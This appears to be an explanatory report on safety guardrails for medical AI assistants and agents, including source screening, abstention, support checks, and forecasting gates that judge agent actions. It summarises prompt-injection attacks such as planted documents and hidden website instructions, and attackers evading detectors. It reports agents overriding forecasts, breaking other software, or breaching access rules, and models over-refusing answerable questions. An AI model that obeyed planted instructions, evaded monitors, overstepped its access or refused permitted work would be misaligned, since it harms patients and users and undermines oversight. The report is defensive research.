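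The same removal has to apply to everything that enters the model, including the user's message, retrieved documents and tool call results. NVIDIA describes a clinical assistant whose input rails can mask sensitive details in the clinician's message, while a retrieval rail keeps out unrelated or sensitive patient documents. The demonstration uses artificial records, and NVIDIA gives no error rates.

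Names are hard for filters to detect because they have no fixed format, and indirect identifiers are even harder. A record without a name or postcode still identifies someone if it gives their district and a rare disease that no one else there has.

Deleting more details makes patients harder to identify but may remove facts that the model needs, such as age, the date of the last dose or a recent trip abroad. Aroua and colleagues conclude that stronger privacy protection often substantially reduces clinical performance, although much of their review concerns methods for protecting training data. The clinic can avoid some of the loss by making details less specific, such as by replacing a birth date with an age.

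### Choosing the sources

At a small clinic, a pharmacist can control which sources the system uses by approving each leaflet and recording its publisher, version and next review date. Systems that collect documents automatically need software to do some of this work, because an outsider may plant a document containing false advice or hidden instructions.

Screening software looks for signs such as odd wording or unusual similarity to other documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one guardrail caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless cases. In another study, attackers who knew how the detectors worked wrote documents to evade them, and some detectors missed about 96 percent of those documents. The studies tested different systems, so the figures don't show a decline in any one guardrail. The results still suggest that the clinic should prefer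 a short list of approved sources to a large collection with automatic screening. Screening for odd text also won't catch a leaflet that is well written but medically wrong.

### Declining to answer when evidence is missing

A search can return relevant text that doesn't answer the question. For example, a user may ask whether ibuprofen is safe for people with kidney disease, and the search may return a leaflet that covers stomach bleeding but omits the risk for those people. The system then needs to *abstain* (decline to answer) and use a fallback.

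Without help, language models often misjudge whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises research in which large models tended to answer wrongly when the text was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient. Models also often answered correctly without sufficient text, because they had learned the facts in training. A strict sufficiency check will therefore block some correct answers. That seems reasonable for medicines, since nobody can trace an answer learned in training to a source.

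In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 30 models decline to answer when they should. They started with questions that strong models could answer from the documents, then had language models alter the question or the documents. The alterations created ambiguity, a contradiction, a gap in the information, a false premise, a mismatch in the level of detail, or a request for an opinion that the facts could not settle. A model should still answer after a slight alteration, but after a larger one it should refuse and give the right reason.

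With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0 percent. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1 percent, and the best model on that task, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4 percent. GPT-4o refused too often on single documents. It missed only 4.3 percent of the refusals it should have made, but refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered.

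These accuracy figures understate how often the models refused to answer, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. The reason still matters because it affects the fallback. The assistant can ask for a missing fact, but a pharmacist has to decide between two leaflets that contradict each other.

Newer models answer more medical questions correctly but have not clearly solved the problem of answering when they should abstain. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6 percent of answerable multiple-choice questions correctly, but it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6 percent of the questions where that was the correct option. The test included 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. The model was given no documents to consult and no warning that some questions had no answer. In earlier research, such warnings raised GPT-4o's rate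 of correct abstention from 3.7 percent to between 44 and 52 percent, so a clinic should include one in its prompt but should not rely on it.

Giving a model more text can make it worse at abstaining. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four models on questions about patients' histories. When the history could not support an answer, the models handled 14.8 percent of questions correctly with the full record and 33.5 percent with only the passages closest in meaning to the question.

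A separate check can do much better on a narrow task. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise when a clinical note lacked the evidence needed to relate events in time. It abstained on 297 of 300 notes from which the researchers had removed or masked the evidence, and answered 148 of 150 intact notes, about 90 percent of them correctly. A check that used a large language model abstained every time the evidence was removed, but only 66.9 percent of the time when only the wording about time was masked. It also abstained on 30 percent of the intact notes. Some altered notes contained a notice that something was missing, so real gaps may be harder to detect.

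The missing fact may also be one the patient left out. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether four models acknowledged the gap. AI judges approved between 66 and 84 percent of a sample of 50 responses, while two independent clinicians approved 52 and 70 percent. The sample is small, and 14 of its 33 distinct prompts were still answerable after the cut, but the results suggest that a clinic shouldn't rely on an AI judge alone to confirm that its assistant asks when information is missing.

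For common questions, the clinic can avoid much of this judgement by listing the facts that each kind of answer requires. Ordinary code can then withhold a dose until the record contains a recent kidney test and a current list of medicines. This code can't detect that an unusual patient needs a test the clinic didn't list.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Even with good evidence, the model may add something of its own. As *VerifAI* (2026) points out, retrieving documents does not guarantee that the answer matches them. A support check compares the two. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, describe a method with three steps:

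1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. A second model compares each claim with the retrieved passages and labels it as supported, contradicted or neither.
3. The software calculates the share of claims that the passages support, which researchers call *faithfulness*.

Ji and colleagues built their tool to evaluate systems, but a clinic could run the same steps before showing a patient an answer. Suppose the patient asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the assistant drafts an answer with four claims.

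| Claim | Does the leaflet support it? |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Yes |
| It can make some blood pressure tablets less effective | Yes |
| Taking it with food can reduce stomach upset | Yes |
| You can take 800 mg three times a day | No, the leaflet gives no dose |

The leaflet supports three of the four claims, so faithfulness is 75 percent. If the clinic's threshold is 70 percent, the answer reaches the patient with the unsupported dose in it. Requiring the leaflet to support every claim would block the answer. Averages become more misleading as answers get longer, because one invented dose among 20 claims still leaves a score of 95 percent.

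The stricter rule produces more false blocks. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims, and its errors are independent. An answer with four supported claims then has about an 81 percent chance of passing (0.95<sup>4</sup>), and an answer with 20 has about a 36 percent chance. The clinic could demand support for every claim about doses, interactions or emergencies and tolerate a few unsupported claims about less serious matters. It could also remove only the claim that failed, but that claim may be a correct warning that the leaflet omits, such as advice to call an ambulance if the face swells.

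Real checkers make many mistakes. Ji and colleagues trained three small models to reproduce the labels of the larger GPT-4.1. The models' combined verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4 percent of claims. Their F1 score was 95.0 out of 100 for claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted, but 52.8 for supported claims and 41.3 for contradicted ones. The high overall agreement therefore came mostly from one easy and presumably common label. The small models made the check practical, taking about 0.3 seconds per claim, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

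The splitting step can also fail, because the second model never receives a claim that the first one misses. The support check covers only what the answer contains, so an answer can score 100 percent and still omit a warning the patient needed.

### When the source is wrong

Suppose regulators halved the maximum dose of a drug last year and the clinic's leaflet still gives the old one. An answer that repeats the old dose passes all four constraints, because the pharmacist approved the leaflet, the patient is allowed to read it, it contains a dose, and it supports the answer. If the model had learned the new dose in training and gave that instead, the support check would block the correct answer.

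A passage can also mislead by omission. Aspirin is unsafe for children with viral infections because it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the retrieved passages did not mention the syndrome, and the checker gave a 93 percent probability that they supported the claim that aspirin is safe for these children.

Their remedy is to consult a second source, a database of medical facts. The database gave the aspirin claim a plausibility of only 5 percent. The software converts both numbers to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), takes a weighted average and converts the result back into a probability:

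combined log-odds = β × log-odds from text + (1 − β) × log-odds from database,

where β is the weight given to the text. The combined probability was 18 percent, so the system rejected the claim.

The database can also be wrong, usually because it is incomplete. One that covered 62.7 percent of the pairs of medical terms in the claims raised the share of one model's claims labelled as contradicted from 14.6 to 27.3 percent. With a database that covered 94.2 percent of the pairs, the share was 13.5 percent. Ji and colleagues attribute the rise to false contradictions and therefore recommend using the database only when the text score is above 70 percent and the database score is below 30 percent. On claims where the database changed the verdict, the combined method agreed with human reviewers 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for text alone.

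An outdated leaflet is mainly a maintenance problem. The clinic can give every document an expiry date, after which the software excludes it from searches until someone reviews it.

### How evidence changes dangerous errors

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the quality of evidence affects safety. Its framework, SaFE-Scale, uses RadSaFE-200, a test of 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist wrote two pieces of evidence for each question. The *clean evidence* briefly explains why the correct answer is right, without giving its letter. The *conflict evidence* adds one distracting or partly conflicting sentence but leaves the correct answer unchanged.

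The radiologist also labelled the 865 answer options, so that the researchers could separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. They counted four kinds of wrong answer:

- A *high-risk error* could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement.
- An *unsafe answer* directly supports an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation.
- A *contradiction* conflicts directly with the clean evidence.
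- *Dangerous overconfidence* is a high-risk or unsafe error that the model repeats consistently.

The researchers measured consistency by asking most models the same question 20 times. Confidence was 100 percent if every answer matched and fell as the answers spread out. An error counted as overconfident if confidence was 80 percent or more. On a question with four options, that threshold required at least 19 of the 20 answers to match.

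Wind and colleagues tested 34 models with openly available weights under six conditions. *Ordinary RAG* supplied text from a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. *Agentic RAG* broke each question into parts, searched for evidence on each answer option and compiled a report. Another condition gave the model as much retrieved text as its input could hold. The table shows percentages averaged across the models.

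| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk error | Unsafe answer | Contradiction | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 73.5 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary RAG | 76.0 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Agentic RAG | 78.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Maximum text | 74.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 |

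Clean evidence helped most by far, but the radiologist wrote it knowing the answer, so no clinic could supply it. Its results show the most that retrieval could achieve. Ordinary RAG delivered only about an eighth of that improvement in accuracy and a quarter of the reduction in high-risk errors. Adding one distracting sentence to the clean evidence raised high-risk errors by about a third but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

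Agentic RAG was more accurate than ordinary RAG and produced fewer contradictions, but dangerous overconfidence rose back to the level seen when models had no evidence. Compared with no evidence, agentic RAG reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18. The two kinds of RAG differed on this measure by 2.3 percentage points, or between four and five questions out of 200. Every model also received the same report for a given question, so one misleading report could affect many models. The result is a good reason to measure dangerous errors separately from accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that agentic retrieval is generally less safe.

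The models' consistency was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Under agentic RAG, average confidence was 96.8 percent on correct answers and 93.0 percent on high-risk errors, too close for a confidence threshold to separate them. Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer changed average results by at most one percentage point. When three models voted, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6 percent of questions, both without evidence and with ordinary RAG.

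The condition explained 45 percent of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model family explained only 8 percent. Much of that difference presumably comes from two conditions in which a radiologist had written an argument for the right answer. The high-risk labels are also uncertain, since a second radiologist agreed with them on only 59.8 percent of options. The test counted declining to answer as wrong, so it could not measure whether a sufficiency check would have prevented the dangerous errors.

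### A proposed runtime for medical agents

Medical agents combine many searches and actions that may each be acceptable alone but not together. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose, but have not built, a *constraint-first runtime* that would turn every request into a plan and check the plan against explicit constraints as it runs.

Their main example is an agent that helps a hospital's cancer specialists. A patient has bowel cancer that has spread, with an activating mutation in a gene called KRAS. The drug cetuximab is contraindicated for patients with this mutation, but a language model might still suggest it. The proposed system would work as follows:

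1. It turns the specialists' question into a series of searches, model calls and checks.
2. It retrieves the patient's mutation and medicines, using only the access that the request permits.
3. A language model drafts possible treatments.
4. A rule that forbids this combination of mutation and drug type fires, so the system issues a warning instead of a recommendation.
5. It records the evidence, the rule and any decision by a clinician to override it.

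The constraints would cover treatment guidelines, correct medical coding, traceable evidence, the patient's history, access policies and clinical uncertainty. Checking the whole plan could also catch a series of individually permitted searches that together reveal information the user isn't allowed to know. Clinicians could depart from softer rules if they signed and gave a reason, but the system would block violations of hard rules.

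The proposal addresses outdated sources by storing guidelines as versioned packages of rules. American cancer guidelines on some topics change several times a year, and the system would update its checks with each version. It would also keep the old versions, so an auditor could check which rules applied when a clinician made a decision.

People still have to write the rules. Zheng and colleagues propose encoding only the parts of guidelines that require little judgement and reusing packages that a wider community maintains. The work could still be considerable, as it was for the cancer-staging system in Gorenshtein and colleagues' review. Warnings may also have little effect if there are too many. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode about 90 percent of drug-interaction alerts that did not account for the individual patient. They suggest starting with one class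 of constraint on real hospital cases and measuring its drawbacks and the problems it catches.

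## Predicting harm before an answer or action takes effect

A predictive harm check forecasts the consequences of an answer or action, and the system uses the forecast to decide whether to let it take effect. By contrast, the runtime that Zheng and colleagues propose would stop a recommendation of cetuximab because someone had written a rule about that drug and that mutation, but nobody can write a rule for every harmful consequence.

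Suppose a patient asks a clinic's AI agent to send all future prescriptions to a holiday address, starting on Monday. The message is polite, the tool call is permitted and the record is the patient's own. But if the patient doesn't leave until Friday, they may go four days without insulin. A check has to predict what would happen after the change to catch this.

### What the check predicts

A content classifier judges the text as written. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) distinguishes risk in a request's wording from risk in its outcome, and describes how models err when these don't match. They refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about what kills a fungal infection fastest, and comply with harmful requests that sound innocent.

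Classifiers and predictive checks overlap. MedGuard classifies answers by whether following them could harm the patient, so it has presumably learned something about consequences. A predictive check differs by making the forecast a separate step, so the software can record the forecast and staff can later compare it with what happened.

A clinical risk model also makes forecasts, but it predicts a patient's illness. It might use age, blood pressure and smoking to estimate the chance of a stroke within ten years. A harm check should estimate the difference that the AI system makes:

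harm from acting = P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does not).

Suppose one patient has a 20 percent chance of a stroke and asks to move an appointment for a hearing test. Moving it doesn't change that chance, so the action does no harm. Another patient looks much healthier, with a 1 percent chance of serious bleeding, but a wrong answer about warfarin would raise that chance by five percentage points, to 6 percent. A clinical risk model could supply one input to the harm check but couldn't replace the check.

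Harm checks are also harder to validate. Researchers can test a model that predicts strokes by following patients for ten years, but when a check blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. Developers therefore rely on simulations or on people's judgements, such as physicians' ratings of how harmful an answer could be.

### Listing the effects of an answer

An early system for answers came from Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*. It takes a user's message, assumes that the main model will give a helpful reply, and forecasts the consequences in four steps:

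1. A language model lists everyone the reply might affect, including people outside the conversation.
2. For each of them, it lists actions that could follow and might harm or benefit them.
3. For each action, it lists the effects and labels their likelihood, their severity and whether they are immediate.
4. A formula combines the effects into one harmfulness score.

The formula is a weighted sum over every person, action and effect:

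harmfulness = Σ γ × W<sub>action</sub> × W<sub>likelihood</sub> × W<sub>severity</sub> × W<sub>immediacy</sub>.

Each W is the weight for a label, and γ reduces the contribution of delayed effects and of benefits. Benefits count as negative harm. The system has 28 adjustable weights, which the researchers fitted to 500 messages labelled harmful or harmless.

Suppose a patient has accidentally taken a double dose of paracetamol and asks what to do. A helpful reply will very probably get the patient the right care, which adds −1 to the reply's harm score. There is a small chance that someone planning an overdose learns something from it, which adds 0.1. If benefits and harms count equally, the total is −0.9, and a system that blocks scores above zero allows the reply. In the fitted version of SafetyAnalyst, however, a benefit counted for only 7.59 percent as much as a harm. With that weight,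 the total is 0.1 − 0.076, or about 0.024, and the system blocks the reply.

It would in fact pass under the fitted weights, because unlikely effects count for almost nothing. All harms above "minor" also count as equally severe. The score is a poor measure of expected harm, since even a small chance of death barely changes it. An operator can at least see and change these weights, which is much harder with an ordinary classifier.

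SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 score of 81.2 out of 100, compared with 71.7 for the guard model WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4. But two collections of unsafe messages made up 88 percent of the examples, so the average is a poor measure of how often each system wrongly blocks harmless messages. On the test that included harmless messages, WildGuard scored slightly higher than SafetyAnalyst on ordinary wording (91.7 against 90.9) and clearly higher on wording designed to mislead (85.5 against 79.6). On the same hardware, SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per message and WildGuard took 0.22.

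SafetyAnalyst bases its forecast on the question, so it can't detect a mistake in the answer. If the main model gives a made-up dose in reply to a harmless question, the forecast will not include it.

### Forecasting an agent's next action

An agent's actions change files, records or objects, so the check has to predict their state afterwards. A *world model* predicts how an action will change a situation. In many recent guardrails, it is a general language model prompted to make these predictions.

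Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, describe these systems with a common notation:

forecast = W(x, a, P; h).

Here W is the world model, x is the current situation and its history, a is the proposed action, P is the set of safety rules, and h is how many steps ahead to look. The forecast includes whether a violation will occur, which rules it would break, and why.

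The system can treat the forecast as advice. The agent's model, π, then receives it and chooses again:

a′ = π(x, a, forecast).

The new action a′ may be the same as the old one, because nothing forces the agent to change it. Alternatively, a gate G can make the forecast binding:

b = G(forecast),

where b either admits the action or sends it back. After a rejection the agent proposes another action, which needs its own forecast. This continues until the gate admits one or the agent runs out of attempts.

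Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that has to publish a report of overall totals, but whose draft still contains private identifiers. With no forecast, the agent may notice the identifiers or publish them. With advice, it can ask for a forecast that warns it to remove them, but it can still publish the draft. With a gate, the software blocks the draft, and the agent has to submit a corrected version for a new check.

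An exact monitor could stop any report that contains a record number in the clinic's standard format, without needing a forecast. A forecast might help when only indirect identifiers remain.

### Forecasts written in words

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They had observed an agent change the computer's main version of Python to get one project running. This fixed the project but broke other software that relied on the old version, and the repair could require reinstalling the whole system.

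SafePred first uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of rules, and adds a general rule that every action should serve the user's task. For each proposed action, the world model describes the immediate change on the screen. It also describes the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that the agent couldn't undo. It does not simulate every later step, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable. The rules that the action would break determine its risk score, r(a), and the gate admits actions for which

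r(a) ≤ τ,

where τ is the threshold. If no action qualifies, the agent uses the forecast to revise its next action and its overall plan.

The researchers tested SafePred with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm contains 100 tasks that involve attacks or the agent's own mistakes. WASP tests whether hidden instructions on websites can hijack an agent. The table gives percentages of tasks.

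| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard (no forecasts) | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

These results are good but provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify every attack in WASP as an immediate risk. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve a long-term risk, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. With the general safety prompt, the agent also followed the rules in all 44 but completed only one of the tasks.

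The paper reports that SafePred completed 35 percent of the long-term tasks, but this seems to be the figure for all 100 tasks. The results for the other 56 tasks imply that it completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25 percent, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

The overall rise in completed tasks may also be partly due to GPT-4o getting help from Qwen3-Max, another capable model. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-Max with a small model trained for the job, compliance on OS-Harm fell to 94 percent and task completion fell to 23 percent, even though the small model was trained on examples from the same benchmark. SafePred increased the average time per task from 79 to 233 seconds and nearly doubled token use.

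### Training one model to forecast and judge

A general language model may forecast many details irrelevant to safety. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model called Vanguard to make forecasts that help it reach the right verdict. In their main example, an agent has set up graphics software that needs the computer's current driver. The agent later plans to install a newer driver for a different task, which would break the graphics software.

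Vanguard reads the record of the agent's work so far and writes a short summary of what will probably happen next. It then reads both and outputs "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe", and only "unsafe" stops the agent.

The researchers trained it on 75,180 partial records of simulated work. During training, each forecast earned a reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to what really followed + λ × usefulness.

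Usefulness is the average score of eight verdicts the model reached with that forecast. The researchers set λ to 0.5. Raising it to 0.75 produced fewer unsafe outcomes but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed on one benchmark from 68.0 to 46.4 percent.

The next table shows how often, in percent, an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe. The middle column gives the best result among six other defences, and the best defence differs from row to row.

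| Benchmark | No guard | Best other defence | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| AgentLAB | 28.8 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2 | 32.3 | 7.5 |

The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which covers plans whose harm appears late, where forecasting should help most. But the researchers measured completion of ordinary tasks only on AgentDojo, where it stayed at 68.0 percent with Vanguard. So a guard that blocked far too much could still score well on the other three benchmarks.

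Xiong and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately on three of the benchmarks. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.2 percent when Vanguard used its own forecasts and 12.3 percent when it judged without them. Giving it a summary of what actually happened next lowered the rate to 5.2 percent. This is fairly direct evidence that the forecasts improve the verdicts, though some of the difference may arise because Vanguard was trained to use a forecast. The researchers also trained each version only once.

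Early warnings were much less reliable. The rate of unsafe outcomes was 28.0 percent when Vanguard could read only the first quarter of the record of the agent's work, 17.5 percent with half of it, and 12.1 percent with three quarters.

### Probabilities from past runs

A forecast can come from counting what an agent did in earlier runs instead of from a language model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, first called Pro2Guard. The paper's example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

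An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination is a *state*. The software then records many runs and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j:

P(j | i) = (n<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (n<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub>),

where n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times the agent made that move, n<sub>i</sub> is the number of moves it made from state i, and k<sub>i</sub> is the number of states it could move to. Adding 1 ensures that a possible move never gets a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

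From the chain, the software calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes if

P<sub>safe</sub> < θ.

For the report with private identifiers, suppose that at each step the agent removes the identifiers with probability 0.7, publishes the draft with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps editing. If removing the identifiers guarantees a safe outcome, then P<sub>safe</sub> = 0.7 + 0.2 × P<sub>safe</sub>, which gives 0.875. This triggers an intervention if the threshold is 0.9, but not if it is 0.8.

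The researchers tested the method on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o mini agent. When P<sub>safe</sub> was too low, the system either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
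| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

How the system responded to predicted harm mattered about as much as the prediction itself. The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs while preserving most of the agent's usefulness.

The threshold was just as important in tests with self-driving software. At 0.3, the system raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest of these would be no use to a driver. At 0.5, it flagged 75 percent of safe scenarios, and at 0.7 it flagged all of them.

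The calculation is fast because the software can work out the probability for each state in advance. But the forecast's accuracy depends on the chosen facts. If nobody included the patient's travel date, the chain couldn't predict the gap in the insulin supply. Each chain in the study also came from only 30 runs. The researchers calculate that formally guaranteeing the accuracy of the household chains would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

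*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is also fast, but it uses a small neural network that learns what to track. The network updates a numerical summary of the agent's work at each step and uses it to estimate both the immediate danger of an action and the risk that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. The first two actions look routine, but they make the third one dangerous. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, and it intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 percent of the unsafe long runs. In a live test the safety rate was 72.9 percent, which means many unsafe runs still got through.

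### Advice compared with a binding gate

Most of these studies compare whole guardrails, so they can't show which part produced the improvement. Zhao and colleagues kept the agent and its tasks the same and changed only how the agent could use the forecasts. The agent worked with no forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, or with a binding gate. They tested four agent models, each of which also served as its own world model.

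The office tasks came from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), a benchmark of 210 tasks in eight fields. Its rules specify which tools an agent may use, which resources it may touch and where information may go. The household tasks came from *IS-Bench* (2025), which simulates a robot doing chores.

On office tasks, *safety adherence* is a score out of 100 that falls when the agent breaks a rule. *Task completion* gives partial credit for unfinished work.

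| Agent model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate raised safety adherence for all four models. Advice raised it for two and lowered it for the other two.

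On household tasks, *confirmed safe success* is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the safety checks confirmed that it did so safely.

| Agent model | Safe success: none | Safe success: advice | Safe success: gate | Any success: none | Any success: advice | Any success: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
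| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

On the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini. These results may differ from the office results partly because the measures differ. An agent can get a high office safety score by doing very little, whereas a household run counts as a safe success only if the agent finishes the job.

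Some of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The study includes three sets of office results for the Qwen agent without forecasts, with safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success on household tasks was 5.5 points lower when advice was available, but the forecasts can't have caused the drop because the model never asked for advice on those tasks. Gemini's 12.6-point gain on household tasks and the gains of 8 to 10 points for Qwen and GLM on office tasks look much more reliable than Gemini's 2.7-point gain on office tasks.

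The gate used 6.31 times as many tokens as the agent alone on office tasks and 3.15 times as many on household tasks, because every proposed action needed a forecast and every rejection led to another proposal.

Advice often failed because the agents didn't ask for it. They requested a forecast in 25 to 47 percent of office runs and in at most 16 percent of household runs. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found the same pattern, especially in larger or more capable models. When agents did request forecasts, they often overrode them with overconfident reasoning.

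Other agents in Zhao and colleagues' study relied too heavily on the forecasts. One prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast before filing it. The world model predicted no violations and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

A gate can fail in a similar way. In one household task, the agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate rejected the action. The forecast included advice to switch off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. The agent then proposed pouring again, and the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although its forecast showed that the strip was still on. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

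### Weaker forecasts further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts themselves by giving seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asking whether a particular later action would be risky. The forecasts covered up to six actions ahead on office tasks, counting the proposed action as the first, and up to three on household tasks.

The most informative measure was *recall*, the share of risky actions that a model predicted:

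recall = risky actions predicted / all risky actions.

A model can have high overall accuracy and very poor recall. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that calls every action safe is right 95 percent of the time and has a recall of zero. Several models had fairly high accuracy but weak recall, and their recall often fell sharply after the first action. For Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks, recall was lower at every later action than at the first, whichever rules and forecasting method the researchers used. Recall didn't always decline, and in some household results it recovered further ahead.

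This is a serious weakness, because delayed harm is the main reason to make forecasts. But the test may exaggerate it. The models had to predict what one agent went on to do in one recorded run, and the same agent might have acted differently in another. The test also didn't directly measure whether the models could identify proposed actions that make harm more likely, which is what a gate has to do, even if it can't predict the exact step at which something will go wrong.

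### Altered forecasts and real outcomes

The researchers tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by altering what the gate and the agent received on office tasks. In the *inverted* condition, they changed each prediction of danger to a prediction of safety, and vice versa. In the *sandbox* condition, they replaced each forecast with a report of what happened when the software carried out the action in a separate copy of the environment.

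| Information supplied | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

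With inverted forecasts, the Qwen agent's safety score rose to 90.1 while its task completion fell to 13.7. This is probably because most proposed actions were safe, so the gate rejected most of them and the agent did too little to break many rules. The result is a strong reason not to judge any gate by its safety score alone.

It does not show that the normal gate worked the same way. With normal forecasts, Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety and lost only 1.2 points of completion, so inaction can hardly explain the gain. GLM gained 10.1 points of safety but lost 8.4 points of completion, so inaction may explain more of its gain.

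In another condition, Zhao and colleagues replaced the written explanations with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6, and its completion fell to 71.9. They take this as evidence that agents don't use forecasts faithfully. But they didn't change the underlying judgement of whether each action was risky, so the forecasts could still have protected the system through the gate, even if the agent learned nothing from the explanations.

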